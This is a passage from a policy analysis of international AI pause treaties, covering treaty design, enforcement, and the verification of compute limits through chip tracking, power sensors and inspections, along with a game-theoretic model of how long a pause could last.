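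The voting rules would therefore work well against a company or a smaller country but badly in a dispute between the founders. No treaty vote can force a superpower to comply, but an independent panel could at least establish the facts before either side resorted to force.

**Under the conditional treaty,** the company might get permission. Its new model would not exist yet, so the auditors would have to judge the previous model, the company's security and its plans for handling danger. They could test partly trained versions later and stop the run if they found something alarming. A company with excellent security and a well-behaved earlier model could probably start, even though the tenfold jump might produce abilities nobody had seen before.

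Under Plan A, the company could go ahead with the training run in 2031 at an audited site if regulators expected the model to be no more capable than top experts, though they might be wrong. In 2036 the run would break the pause. If the US government allowed it anyway, China could disable or destroy America's newest data centres.

### Countries that stay outside

A deal between the United States and China would not last if other countries could keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause began. If both countries paused, they expect the next competitor would take a couple of years to catch up.

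The draft agreement uses access to AI chips to encourage other countries to join. Only members could own large clusters of these chips, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to anyone else. The threat is powerful because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the machines that print their finest patterns. But a country that cannot buy chips has more reason to make its own. China has already begun to do so in response to American export controls, though few other countries could do the same within several years.

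Beijing claims Taiwan and would object if it signed the agreement as a state. The draft therefore follows a precedent from nuclear diplomacy. Taiwan is outside the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a separate arrangement.

Members would also want to be able to leave if a country outside the agreement caught up. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a case where China and the NATO countries have signed and a non-member then acquires enough chips to match them. He recommends letting a member leave with four months' notice, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time.

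Scher and colleagues would require a country to give a year's notice before leaving and to give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. They want to deter withdrawal because one departure could restart the race. However, a government may refuse to join if leaving means surrendering an industry. Finke's four-month notice period would probably attract more members, but a country could use that time to prepare a large training run.

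### Models that anyone can download

Once people have copied the published weights of an open-weight model, no treaty can undo the release. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them.

Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models and try only to prevent large improvements to them, by limiting further training to 10^23 FLOP. This limit is easier to evade than the main one, since 16 H100s outside a monitored facility could reach it in about ten weeks. Users can also improve a model's results with better instructions, which the research ban does not cover.

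This approach relies on a judgement, made in August 2025, that the models available then could not do much to help build superintelligence. That now looks doubtful, given METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's work on new models. The draft warned that delay would weaken the agreement. If someone releases a model that can do most AI research, a cap on training will no longer be enough, and governments will also have to monitor how people use existing models.

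Plan A would ban open-weight releases, which would stop the problem from growing but would also take useful tools away from researchers and small companies. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a defender of the plan conceded that it would still work reasonably well without the ban. That seems optimistic for models close to the top-expert level, because people could run copies beyond the reach of either government during the pause.

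### Sanctions, sabotage and force

No police force enforces ordinary treaties. Finke thinks that unless countries can switch off one another's AI chips, their main reason to comply will be to protect their reputations. That might be enough while everyone expects the agreement to last, but a country that believed it was months away from a permanent advantage could decide to break the agreement and accept the damage to its reputation.

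Under the draft agreement, members would first respond with trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, they could use cyberattacks, seize chips or destroy facilities, even in countries that had never signed. An attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly, minimize civilian harm, take no territory and stop once the danger had passed. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

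Using force could start the kind of war the agreement is meant to make less likely. A promise by members not to retaliate does not bind outsiders, and members might break it. Scher and colleagues reply that force must be available as a last resort to deter governments that see superintelligence as a prize. They point to the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges in about 2010, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor any other target they mention had nuclear weapons, so these cases offer little guidance on how to stop a nuclear power.

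The legal basis is also weak. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. A government that believed the model might kill everyone would probably act anyway, but other governments would have good legal grounds to object.

Plan A is designed to allow enforcement without bloodshed. Each side would build new data centres that the other could disable, either with a kill switch or by attacking them in a third country. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the example of American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. A country that broke the deal would lose the computing power it had gained since signing.

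This is better than threatening to bomb a rival's territory, but it doesn't affect older chips. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, the chips that existed when the agreement began would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. But they could still train models as large as those trained in the year the countries signed, and with better methods. False alarms are also a danger, because a government that wrongly suspected an attack on its data centres might disable the other side's first and end the agreement.

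Scher and colleagues mention kill switches and third-country sites but leave both out of their draft. Including them would probably make the draft safer, because China would then have an option between imposing sanctions and bombing Virginia.

### Sharing the benefits

Most countries have no frontier developer. They too would lose the benefits of better AI under a halt, and they would have little say in the decision. In return, the draft mainly offers them continued access to chips and existing models under supervision. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a similar trade, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology.

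Anything a country can use for peaceful purposes might also help it break out of the agreement later. The draft would therefore usually let members buy chips, which last only a few years, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of chipmaking equipment, because a factory can supply a rival programme long after its owner has left the agreement. Giving members remote access to a monitored data centre would be safer than selling them chips, but the host country could cut them off.

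Scholefield and colleagues describe one proposal that would attract members with access to markets and a share of the gains from AI. Under another, certified countries would restrict trade in AI with uncertified ones. The gains would depend on how strict the agreement is. If audited companies can keep scaling, members can get new models, but under a halt they can get little beyond wider use of old ones. Wider use could still give a poor country better medical advice and schooling.

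Plan A would create more benefits to distribute, because it allows AI to reach the level of top experts. Small countries would gain only if the two founders shared those benefits, and the founders would have little reason to do so unless they needed those countries' help.

### Could the enforcing body become too powerful?

An organisation strong enough to stop AI development anywhere could abuse its power, and critics could cite several provisions of the draft agreement. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a model with slightly more than 10^22 FLOP would need written consent from American and Chinese inspectors, even though renting the chips would cost less than $6,000 at $2 per chip per hour. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments. Those two governments could also amend the treaty for everyone, while other members could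 only make recommendations.

The right to leave would also give members other than the founders little protection. A country that left would lose its large clusters and could still face an attack if the founders thought it was trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they think one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They are probably right that this would concentrate power more than anything in their treaty would. But that outcome is uncertain, whereas the founders would have their special powers from the first day. They suggest narrow authority, transparency and shared control as safeguards. Letting other members vote on amendments and setting up a court to hear complaints would strengthen these safeguards, though decisions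 would take longer.

Some proposals reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues would give one international laboratory the sole right to train the largest models. This would concentrate power more than an inspectorate would, because an inspectorate can only stop others from building a dangerous system, while the laboratory would own one. Whoever controlled the laboratory, or stole its models' weights, would have no rival. The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose avoids this by leaving development to companies and spreading the power to order a pause across several national institutes.

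Plan A spreads power by letting each country regulate its own companies. Its critics worry about surveillance, because governments would monitor most of the world's AI computing. In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the plan's defender replies that more countries and companies would have frontier AI than under most alternatives, and that the public would know far more about how they trained it. The defender would also accept more AI services that keep no record of what users ask.

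Because the plan has no central authority, nobody can settle a dispute. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan contains no decision procedures. Suppose that in 2034 American regulators think a new model is still below the top-expert level and Chinese regulators think it is above. Each government can inspect the evidence, but neither has to accept the other's reading of it. If talks fail, China can either tolerate the model or shut down American data centres.

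## Could anyone check that the limits are kept?

A binding agreement needs verification because two governments can't debate what a model can do unless both know it exists. If the agreement restricts training and research, a verifier has to find out where the AI chips are, what they are running, and whether anyone is continuing restricted research elsewhere.

A good answer to one of these questions is little use without good answers to the others. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in their RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that a cheater will choose the route least likely to be detected. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared data centres but only 20% at secret ones, a sensible cheater would build a secret one and face a 20% risk of being caught.

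### Finding the chips

How hard the chips are to find depends mainly on how low the limit is. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10^26 FLOP and somebody secretly plans one. One chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 8,000 years. Finishing in 90 days would take about 32,000 of these chips. If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kW, the site needs about 45 MW.

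| Size of run | Chips needed for 90 days | Power | Likely cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 45 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled plant |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | Mostly air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.45 MW | Ordinary commercial cooling units |

The last column matters because data centres are recognisable in satellite images largely by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that outsiders can detect most sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s, unless someone has deliberately hidden them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Their figure comes from a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below. Two of the four it missed had a capacity of 0.5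 MW, about what a run of 10^24 FLOP needs. Intelligence agencies can probably do better than one researcher with public images, but Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out well-hidden sites with as many as 100,000 chips.

Electricity records have the same limitation. The world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to investigate one by one. It has 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and loads that small also resemble those of many ordinary businesses.

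A ban at 10^26 FLOP therefore leaves a fair margin for detection, since a 90-day run of that size would draw more than four times as much power as the smallest site that satellites reliably detect. A run just above the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would draw less than a twentieth of that site's power. At the higher chip efficiency they assume, the run would need only about 130 chips.

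Even the high limit's margin could disappear. A cheater could fit the larger run into a 10 MW site by taking 13 months over it. Distributed training could divide the run's 45 MW among seven sites drawing about 6.4 MW each. If chips became twice as energy-efficient, the whole run would need 23 MW, and after two more doublings, less than 6 MW. Better training methods also force the limit down. With a threefold improvement each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP has to drop to 10^24 in just over four years, so monitoring gets harder for as long as the agreement lasts.

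For these reasons, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that governments track chips instead of searching for buildings. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each new one at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre. There they would count random samples and install cameras to check that no chips were removed. Scher and Thiergart thought this was already technically possible if governments let the inspectors in. They expected that developing a secure way for chips to report their location would take at least two more years. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering timed signals from several servers, but anyone who extracted its secret key could make another chip impersonate it.

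The chips that already exist are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips, of which researchers had traced 15.7 million to an owner. They think further work could reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million. A million chips could carry out about 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, or about 3,000 runs of 10^24. Many of the missing chips probably belong to small, law-abiding companies, and nobody could easily gather them in one place. But a verifier enforcing the low limit would have to account for nearly all of them, because a cheater needs only about 1 in 3,000 of them.

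### Checking what the chips are running

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to know what it does. Baker and colleagues propose that the operator confidentially declare its chips and the work it runs on them. Verifiers would then check that the declaration is true, that the work is allowed and that the chips did nothing else. The paper describes six largely independent layers of checks.

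| Layer | What it could detect | What it could miss | Readiness | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | False claims about what a chip ran | Anything a hacked or sabotaged chip conceals | Versions exist, but attackers could probably defeat them | Chip designs; models and data if the protection fails |
| Network taps | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Traffic the taps don't reach | Needs research; the strongest version needs redesigned hardware | Models, code and data passing between chips |
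| Analog sensors, with re-runs of declared work | Time or energy that the declared work cannot explain | Hidden work within the margin of error | Early laboratory tests | Models, code and data needed for the re-runs |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation an employee knows about | Projects with a few loyal staff | Could start soon | Anything else an employee chooses to disclose |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict each other | Well-prepared liars | Could start soon | Trade or military secrets, if questions stray |
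| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and plans | Well-guarded projects | Already in use | Anything the spies can reach |

These layers were designed for operations that use thousands of chips over several months. The 320-chip run is below that scale, so even a complete set of layers might not enforce a limit as low as 10^24 FLOP.

**Security features inside chips** would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, which could keep a signed record of the chip's work. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed test on encrypted data without showing each other the data. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. Manufacturers could also make chips that block banned work, which would help even in a data centre that inspectors never found.

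However, both sides would have to trust the hardware. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's versions of such features during 2024. Chinese officials would also have to trust chips designed by American companies. Manufacturers can rarely fix a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If chips need a licence to run, whoever issues the licences could also shut down a rival's computers. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger.

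**Network taps** are separate devices that record data as it moves between chips. They can be simpler than an AI chip, and both sides can examine the design. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a version that captures everything entering or leaving a data centre and stores a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data changes. The operator may later have to show that its declared work matches the hashes. This would expose undeclared work at a known site but not at an unknown one. Engineers would have to redesign some of the data centre's fastest hardware to record what passes between individual chips. Operators would also have to leave the data unencrypted or hand over the key, which would make theft easier.

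**Analog sensors** measure physical effects such as power use. Every operation takes energy, so readings from a meter on the power cable can be used to calculate the most computation a machine could have done. Meters alone cannot confirm that the declared work took place, so verifiers would also re-run randomly chosen parts of it on computers they trust.

Power readings can distinguish between uses of a chip quite well when the operator is honest. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, separated training from other work on a single Nvidia H200 with 97% accuracy. Cheating makes the task harder, because the energy an operation needs varies with how the chip performs it. Suppose honest work occupies half of a machine's capacity and could plausibly take between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation. An operator who needs only 1 unit can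 use the other 0.5 for hidden work. If the hidden work also takes 1 unit per operation, it can occupy a quarter of the machine's capacity. If verifiers narrow the plausible range to between 1 and 1.1 units, the hidden share falls to 5%.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured these ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. With the strictest extra conditions, including re-runs of the declared work, it fell to 5.9%. If that margin held for a whole data centre, an operator could hide a 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP in one with about 5,400 chips. Hiding a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 545,000 chips, so a high limit is easier to police at declared sites too.

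A later experiment was more encouraging. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that GPUs drew during permitted work and then looked for departures from it. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained banned training, including training disguised in five ways. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate, 10,000 monitors would give inspectors about 27,000 false alarms a day. The method also fails without warning if the operator corrupts the first recording by training during it. Both experiments suggest that sensors are useful only when verifiers have independent knowledge of the declared work.

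Scher and Thiergart suggest a restriction that needs less interpretation. Inspectors could let chips in groups of, for example, 128 exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The slow connection could carry text answers to users but would not let the groups be combined efficiently in a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

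**Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence** rely on large projects being hard to keep secret. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each member of a secret project that size had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. A government could choose those 20 for their loyalty and watch them closely. As AI takes over more of the work, the project may need even fewer people.

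Interviews can catch people who would never volunteer information, because members of a group who are hiding something have to keep their stories consistent. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without permission, but a country without a large agency has to trust someone else's evidence.

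If each of the six layers had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, a cheater would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But a hidden data centre built with existing chips has no taps, sensors or new security features, so only the three layers that rely on people and spies apply to it. On the same assumption, the cheater would escape those three 12.5% of the time. Those layers would also fail together if the project were small and well guarded.

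Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that cheaters will probably be able to get round its technical layers until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart found that most methods needed years of development. They were hopeful mainly because access can often replace technology. An inspector who can enter a data centre at any time does not need a perfect sensor, but a government has to be willing to allow this.

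### Why research is harder to check

The strictest agreements restrict research as well as training runs. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers how governments could check compliance with the research limits, but does not settle which research they should ban.

The main difficulty is that research can leave almost no physical trace. Scher cites Peter Barnett's 2025 study of the new methods behind two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those methods with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The draft agreement lets anyone own 16 without monitoring, and Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

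However, many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, so a secret team running small experiments would eventually need more chips or have to run its method in a monitored data centre. Inspectors could review the code of every training run there for unfamiliar methods. This check seems especially valuable because it makes a secret discovery harder to use even if nobody detects it.

Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret government projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups who reject the ban. He thinks it is reasonable to estimate that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, well above the few thousand at the leading companies.

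He lists 28 possible measures. Governments could use whistleblower rewards, intelligence, search warrants and sting operations against secret projects. An American programme for reporting financial crime pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Companies with dangerous expertise would have to declare themselves and accept resident auditors, automatic review of their code and monitoring software on work computers. Some researchers might have to register their plans in advance, submit results before publication, or work in secure rooms without their phones.

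Scher also estimates that criminal penalties would cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. It could be too optimistic if AI systems can do most of the research, because anyone with such a system and some unmonitored chips could continue without recruiting human experts who might reveal the work. Governments would at least face fewer legal objections to monitoring an AI system than to monitoring a person.

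Some measures restrict people's freedom far more than others. A confidential telephone line for whistleblowers intrudes on hardly anyone. Monitoring software records the ordinary work of people who aren't suspected of anything, and a government could use the software to find critics or steal inventions. Scher acknowledges the danger of political repression and of suppressing legitimate research. He suggests that automated systems do most of the checking and pass only suspicious cases to people.

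Automation would still leave a burden on science. If 30,000 researchers each registered five plans a year and the system wrongly flagged 2% of them, it would delay 3,000 lawful projects a year. Some researchers, including safety researchers, would avoid any subject close to a banned one, even though safety research often requires studying how capable models work. A narrow ban with published examples would limit this harm, but it would also allow more research that contributes to AI progress indirectly.

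### What nuclear inspection can teach

The closest existing example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors count and weigh the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare buildings with their plans to check for hidden rooms or pipes. They could use many of the same methods on AI chips, which are also expensive, countable and made in few places.

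Nuclear inspectors have advantages that AI inspectors would lack, though. Enriching uranium leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth, and training a model leaves nothing comparable. Fuel for most power reactors also needs much more enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, whereas an AI chip can switch from running a service for customers to training a banned model within seconds.

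Inspections of declared sites can miss secret activity elsewhere. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared while the government ran a secret weapons programme at other sites. Governments afterwards gave the agency wider powers to look for undeclared activity. But even strong inspection powers may go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse, but no country has ever demanded one.

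Nuclear rivals also rely on their own evidence. American and Soviet arms treaties from 1972 onwards allowed each side to monitor the other by satellite and similar means, and forbade interfering with this monitoring. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. An AI agreement would probably also need both a neutral body to inspect known sites and national intelligence agencies to look for unknown ones.

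Inspection can also reveal too much. Baker and colleagues, citing the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, write that states have needed ways to verify arms agreements without leaking information that endangers their security. Under the New START treaty, for example, American and Russian inspectors could count the warheads on a missile, but the host could cover them to hide their design.

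Counting chips is the AI equivalent of counting warheads. It reveals to a rival where the data centres are, which could help it choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were. Checking what the chips run is far more sensitive. Counting warheads gives an inspector no way to acquire one, but a rival that copied a model's weights would have the model itself.

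One proposed solution is a small computer centre that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and protects the computers, so it can trust the result. The operator controls everything that leaves the building, so it can limit the answer to "complies" or "does not comply". Both sides would also have to take apart random samples of the sensors and taps to check for built-in means of spying or sabotage. The centre would still need protection against state hackers, which AI companies cannot yet provide.

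How much openness is required depends on the agreement. A treaty that allows training if a model passes safety tests requires the most, because inspectors have to examine the model. A halt requires less at known sites, because inspectors can confirm that a machine is off without learning what was on it. But a lasting halt also requires a low limit on training, and the lower the limit, the smaller the hidden sites that inspectors have to find.

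## How long could a pause last?

A pause gets harder to maintain the longer it lasts, even if everyone complies. Chips pile up in data centres, so a country that later decides to cheat can move faster. Researchers find better training methods, so a fixed limit on compute restrains developers less each year. The parties must also decide at some point whether the danger has passed, and they may disagree.

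### A model of two countries

Gan's November 2026 model estimates how long a leader and a follower would keep to a pause. Both stop making their AI more capable, but they continue safety research and keep adding chips. The leader mainly worries that the follower will secretly resume and overtake it.

The follower can advance through its own research or by learning from the leader, for instance from published papers. Gan calls this learning diffusion. It slows as the follower catches up, because there is less left to learn. If G is the gap between the two countries, a is the follower's monthly progress from its own research, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, then

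follower's monthly progress = a + δG.

If the leader halts and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ months.

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind, and diffusion at first accounts for about four-fifths of its progress. At its initial speed, the follower would close the gap in six months, but because diffusion fades, it takes 12. A leader that halted alone could stay ahead for that year. If it slowed down instead, it could stay ahead for longer and would need to use only about 0.9% of its compute for capability research, though its lead would shrink almost to nothing.

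But the follower's own research speeds up as it gets more chips. Gan assumes that each country's compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause needs only 8.61 months to catch up, and one that waits two years needs 5.74, even though neither country's AI has improved in the meantime.

The leader's response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The example sets the restart time to zero, so the window equals the catch-up time. Inspectors have to expose a secret programme within this window for the leader to respond in time.

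### When does monitoring cost too much?

Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both comply and 1 point if both race. If one country secretly advances and its rival never responds, the cheater gets 3.2 points and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the rival resumes racing and each country gets 1 point.

Suppose inspectors would expose a secret programme m times a month on average. The chance that it escapes them for a whole window of w months is e^(−mw). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

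2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2 × e^(−mw), which means m ≥ 0.383/w.

At the start of the pause, the window (w) is 12 months, so monitoring must produce at least 0.032 findings per month (m), or about one every 31 months. A shorter window requires more monitoring.

Monitoring costs each country 27m points. Each gains 1.5 points from cooperating instead of racing, so neither will pay for m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. An agreement therefore needs a level of monitoring that satisfies

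0.383/w ≤ m ≤ 0.056.

The window falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, a country that monitored enough to deter cheating would lose more points from the monitoring than it gained from the pause. At month 24, for example, it would end up with 0.70 points, less than it gets from racing.

The date moves a long way when the inputs change.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
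|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and relies only on its own research | It never starts |
| The countries are equal, and a secret advance equal to 12 months of full-speed progress is decisive | 12.4 |

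Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer. In the example, it lowers the assumed risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of complying from 2.5 to 2.6 points. Cheating becomes less tempting, both countries will pay more for monitoring, and a window of 5.44 months is enough. The figure for cheaper monitoring is capped at 31.8 months only because Gan's pause ends after 36 months. Beyond that point, both sides would restart before a cheater could catch up.

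### How far to trust the dates

Gan describes the calibration as illustrative. The six-month gap is realistic, since Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. The 12-month catch-up time is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the diffusion rate to fit it. Nobody has measured the payoffs or the price of monitoring, and the date depends heavily on both.

The model also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat, which it may not be. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first, in month 39.6. If only the final winner mattered, the follower would gain much less by cheating.

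The threat to restart must also be believable. The example assumes a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. In the more dangerous scenario behind Gan's simulations, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join a race, so its threat does not deter the follower. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, cooperation is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days.

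A more serious limitation is that deterrence may not stop a government that misjudges the odds. At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors have only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. That is enough to make cheating worse than complying on Gan's payoffs, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring, which would lower each country's payoff by 5.2 points in return for a gain of 1.5. The dates therefore show how long governments might prefer to comply, but protection against a reckless government could end sooner.

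Still, the direction of the result seems right. If both sides keep adding chips, a cheater can move faster in the third year than in the first, whatever the exact payoffs. Inspections that take ten months to expose a secret programme are therefore fast enough for one that starts on the first day of the pause but too slow for one that starts a year later.

### What this means for a five-year pause

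Plan A's pause would run from 2035 to 2040, far beyond any date in the table. Planning a longer pause does not by itself help. When Gan extended the planned pause to 72 months in a version with slower AI progress, the agreement still failed at about month 19.

If compute kept doubling every six months, each country would have about a thousand times as much after five years. Extending Gan's calculation to month 60 gives a catch-up time of about five weeks. The agreement would last that long only if monitoring cost about a sixth of what the example assumes. The comparison is rough because Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A's begins when AI reaches the level of top experts.

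The most direct remedy would be to limit the number of chips as well as their use. If compute did not grow, the follower's research would not speed up, and the follower would still need at least 12 months to catch up, however late it started. Guarding the leader's ideas would also help. Halving their diffusion adds 2.9 months to the initial catch-up time, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. A drawback of Plan A's openness about training methods is that it gives a cheater more to learn from.

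### Better methods erode a fixed limit

The two countries Gan describes stop looking for better training methods during the pause. If an agreement caps training compute but allows this research to continue, the cap gets weaker every year as training methods improve.

Effective compute is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the improvement in methods since a chosen date. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a run at the limit has 27 times as much effective compute after three years (3 × 3 × 3). If it falls sixfold each year, the run has 216 times as much.

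A cap on training compute would still slow AI down. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. With methods also improving threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year without a cap and threefold with one. Over three years, it would grow 1,728-fold without a cap, compared with 27-fold under one.

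How fast methods improve is very uncertain. The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5 from the length of tasks AI can complete, but takes a key number from only two model families. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about six. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, reviews these estimates and offers a best guess of ten. The highest figure is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach each level of ability.

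| Estimate | Yearly fall in the compute needed | Range | Value of a fixed limit after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 27× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5× | Depends on the models used | 43× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2× to 50× | 216× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1,000× |
| MIRI | 60× | 16× at the median level of ability | 216,000× |

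The estimates differ so much because developers seldom publish their training compute, which leaves few models to compare. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. As Epoch AI points out, treating that as a monthly trend would imply a 244-million-fold (5^12) improvement a year. The evidence supports an estimate of "several times a year", with little more precision.

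Negotiators would need a more precise estimate of how fast methods improve, because they would have to lower the compute limit at the same rate. If they cut it threefold a year while methods improved sixfold, the limit would in effect be eight times looser after three years. To keep up with the sixfold rate, they would have to cut a limit of 10^24 FLOP to about 5 × 10^21 over those three years, which is below the level at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires any approval. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

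A cap might also slow improvements in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data could account for most of the gains between 2017 and 2023. Both changes help more in larger training runs. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most progress is like this, developers who cannot train larger models will also gain less from better methods.

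This is encouraging but unproven. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI thinks that better training data explains much of the recent progress, and developers could keep improving data under a cap. They could also train small models on the answers of existing large ones. That would not improve on the most capable models, but it could let developers reproduce today's best abilities on small, unmonitored clusters.

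AI systems could speed up the erosion by doing the research themselves. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For that to happen, AI would have to take over research tasks fast enough, and each doubling of total research effort would have to more than double the work a chip can do. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 doublings of that work per doubling of effort, barely above the threshold, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model also leaves out the compute researchers need for experiments and training, which a cap would restrict. Still, the result adds to the case for monitoring how people use existing models during a pause.

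### Would AI jump ahead when the pause ended?

Critics of a pause argue that it would create an "overhang", a stock of chips and ideas that developers would use all at once when the pause ended. *Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the argument that gradual progress lets developers find and fix problems in fairly simple systems, whereas a jump would confront them with a system far more powerful than any they had seen.

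The possible size of the jump depends on which kinds of progress continue during the pause. *From AGI to ASI* reports that compute per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year and that spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year. If both trends continued for five years, developers would have about 740 times as much computing power. Better chips would account for a factor of only 7.6, and nearly all the rest would come from buying more of them. Better methods could multiply the total by another 243 if they improved threefold each year.

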